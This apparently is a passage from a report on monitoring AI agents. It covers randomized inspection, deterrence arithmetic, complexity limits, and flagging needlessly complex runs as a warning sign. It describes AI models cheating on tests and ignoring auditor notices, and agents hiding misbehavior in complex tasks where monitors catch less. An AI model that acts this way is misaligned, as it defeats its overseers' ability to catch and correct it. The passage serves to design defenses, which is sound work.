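This guarantee holds even if the violator knows the split. An inspector who can visit only one site a day can get the same result by choosing a site at random each morning, with a 75% chance of picking the complex one, as long as nobody learns the choice in advance. This helps in monitoring AI agents, since operators may not be able to keep their general methods secret.

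Equalizing the catch rates can reduce the total caught if most misbehavior is accidental. Suppose 90% of accidental misbehavior occurs at the simple site because most of the work happens there. The inspector would catch 42% of it with an equal split of effort but only 22.5% with the 25/75 split. In this example, the 25/75 split is best overall only if violators who choose their site cause more than about 72% of the harm.

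In practice the conflict is probably milder, because the first careful reading of a simple task catches most of the misbehavior in it. An operator could then move effort to complex tasks without missing much more in the simple ones. Martin and Roger's monitors, for example, caught more bad actions in long transcripts when they checked more often.

Inspection can also deter a violator. If escaping brings a gain G, getting caught brings a loss L, and the catch rate is p, misbehaving pays on average only when

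(1 − p) × G > p × L

At a catch rate of 15%, the loss from being caught has to be more than 5.7 times the gain to deter the violator, while at 22.5%, 3.4 times is enough. It is unclear what an AI agent would count as a loss, and three of the five models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's tests hardly responded to the auditor notice. Overseers of such models would have to rely on catching or blocking misbehavior.

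### Limiting complexity

A company that runs AI agents can often limit how many files an agent may alter at once, or require it to deliver a large project in parts that reviewers can check separately. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of test design. Removing an agent's internet access limits both the situations it can choose from and what it can do in them.

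Such limits have costs. Some work is complex however people organize it, and dividing it can remove context that a monitor needs.

Operators could also treat needless complexity as a warning. They could detect it by giving the same task to several agents and looking for a run that touched far more files or took far more steps than the others. This would be weak evidence of misbehavior. If one run in 1,000 were bad, and 60% of bad runs and 10% of good ones were needlessly complex, only about one in 170 needlessly complex runs would be bad. That could justify a closer look, but stopping every such run would waste a lot of good work.

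Agents that are stuck also produce long, tangled runs, so a run like this would not show whether an agent was struggling or hiding misbehavior. Operators have reason to check on both. If training penalized needless complexity, an agent that wanted to hide misbehavior would have to do it in tasks that are inherently complex. Operators can often recognize those tasks before the work begins and assign their best monitors to them.
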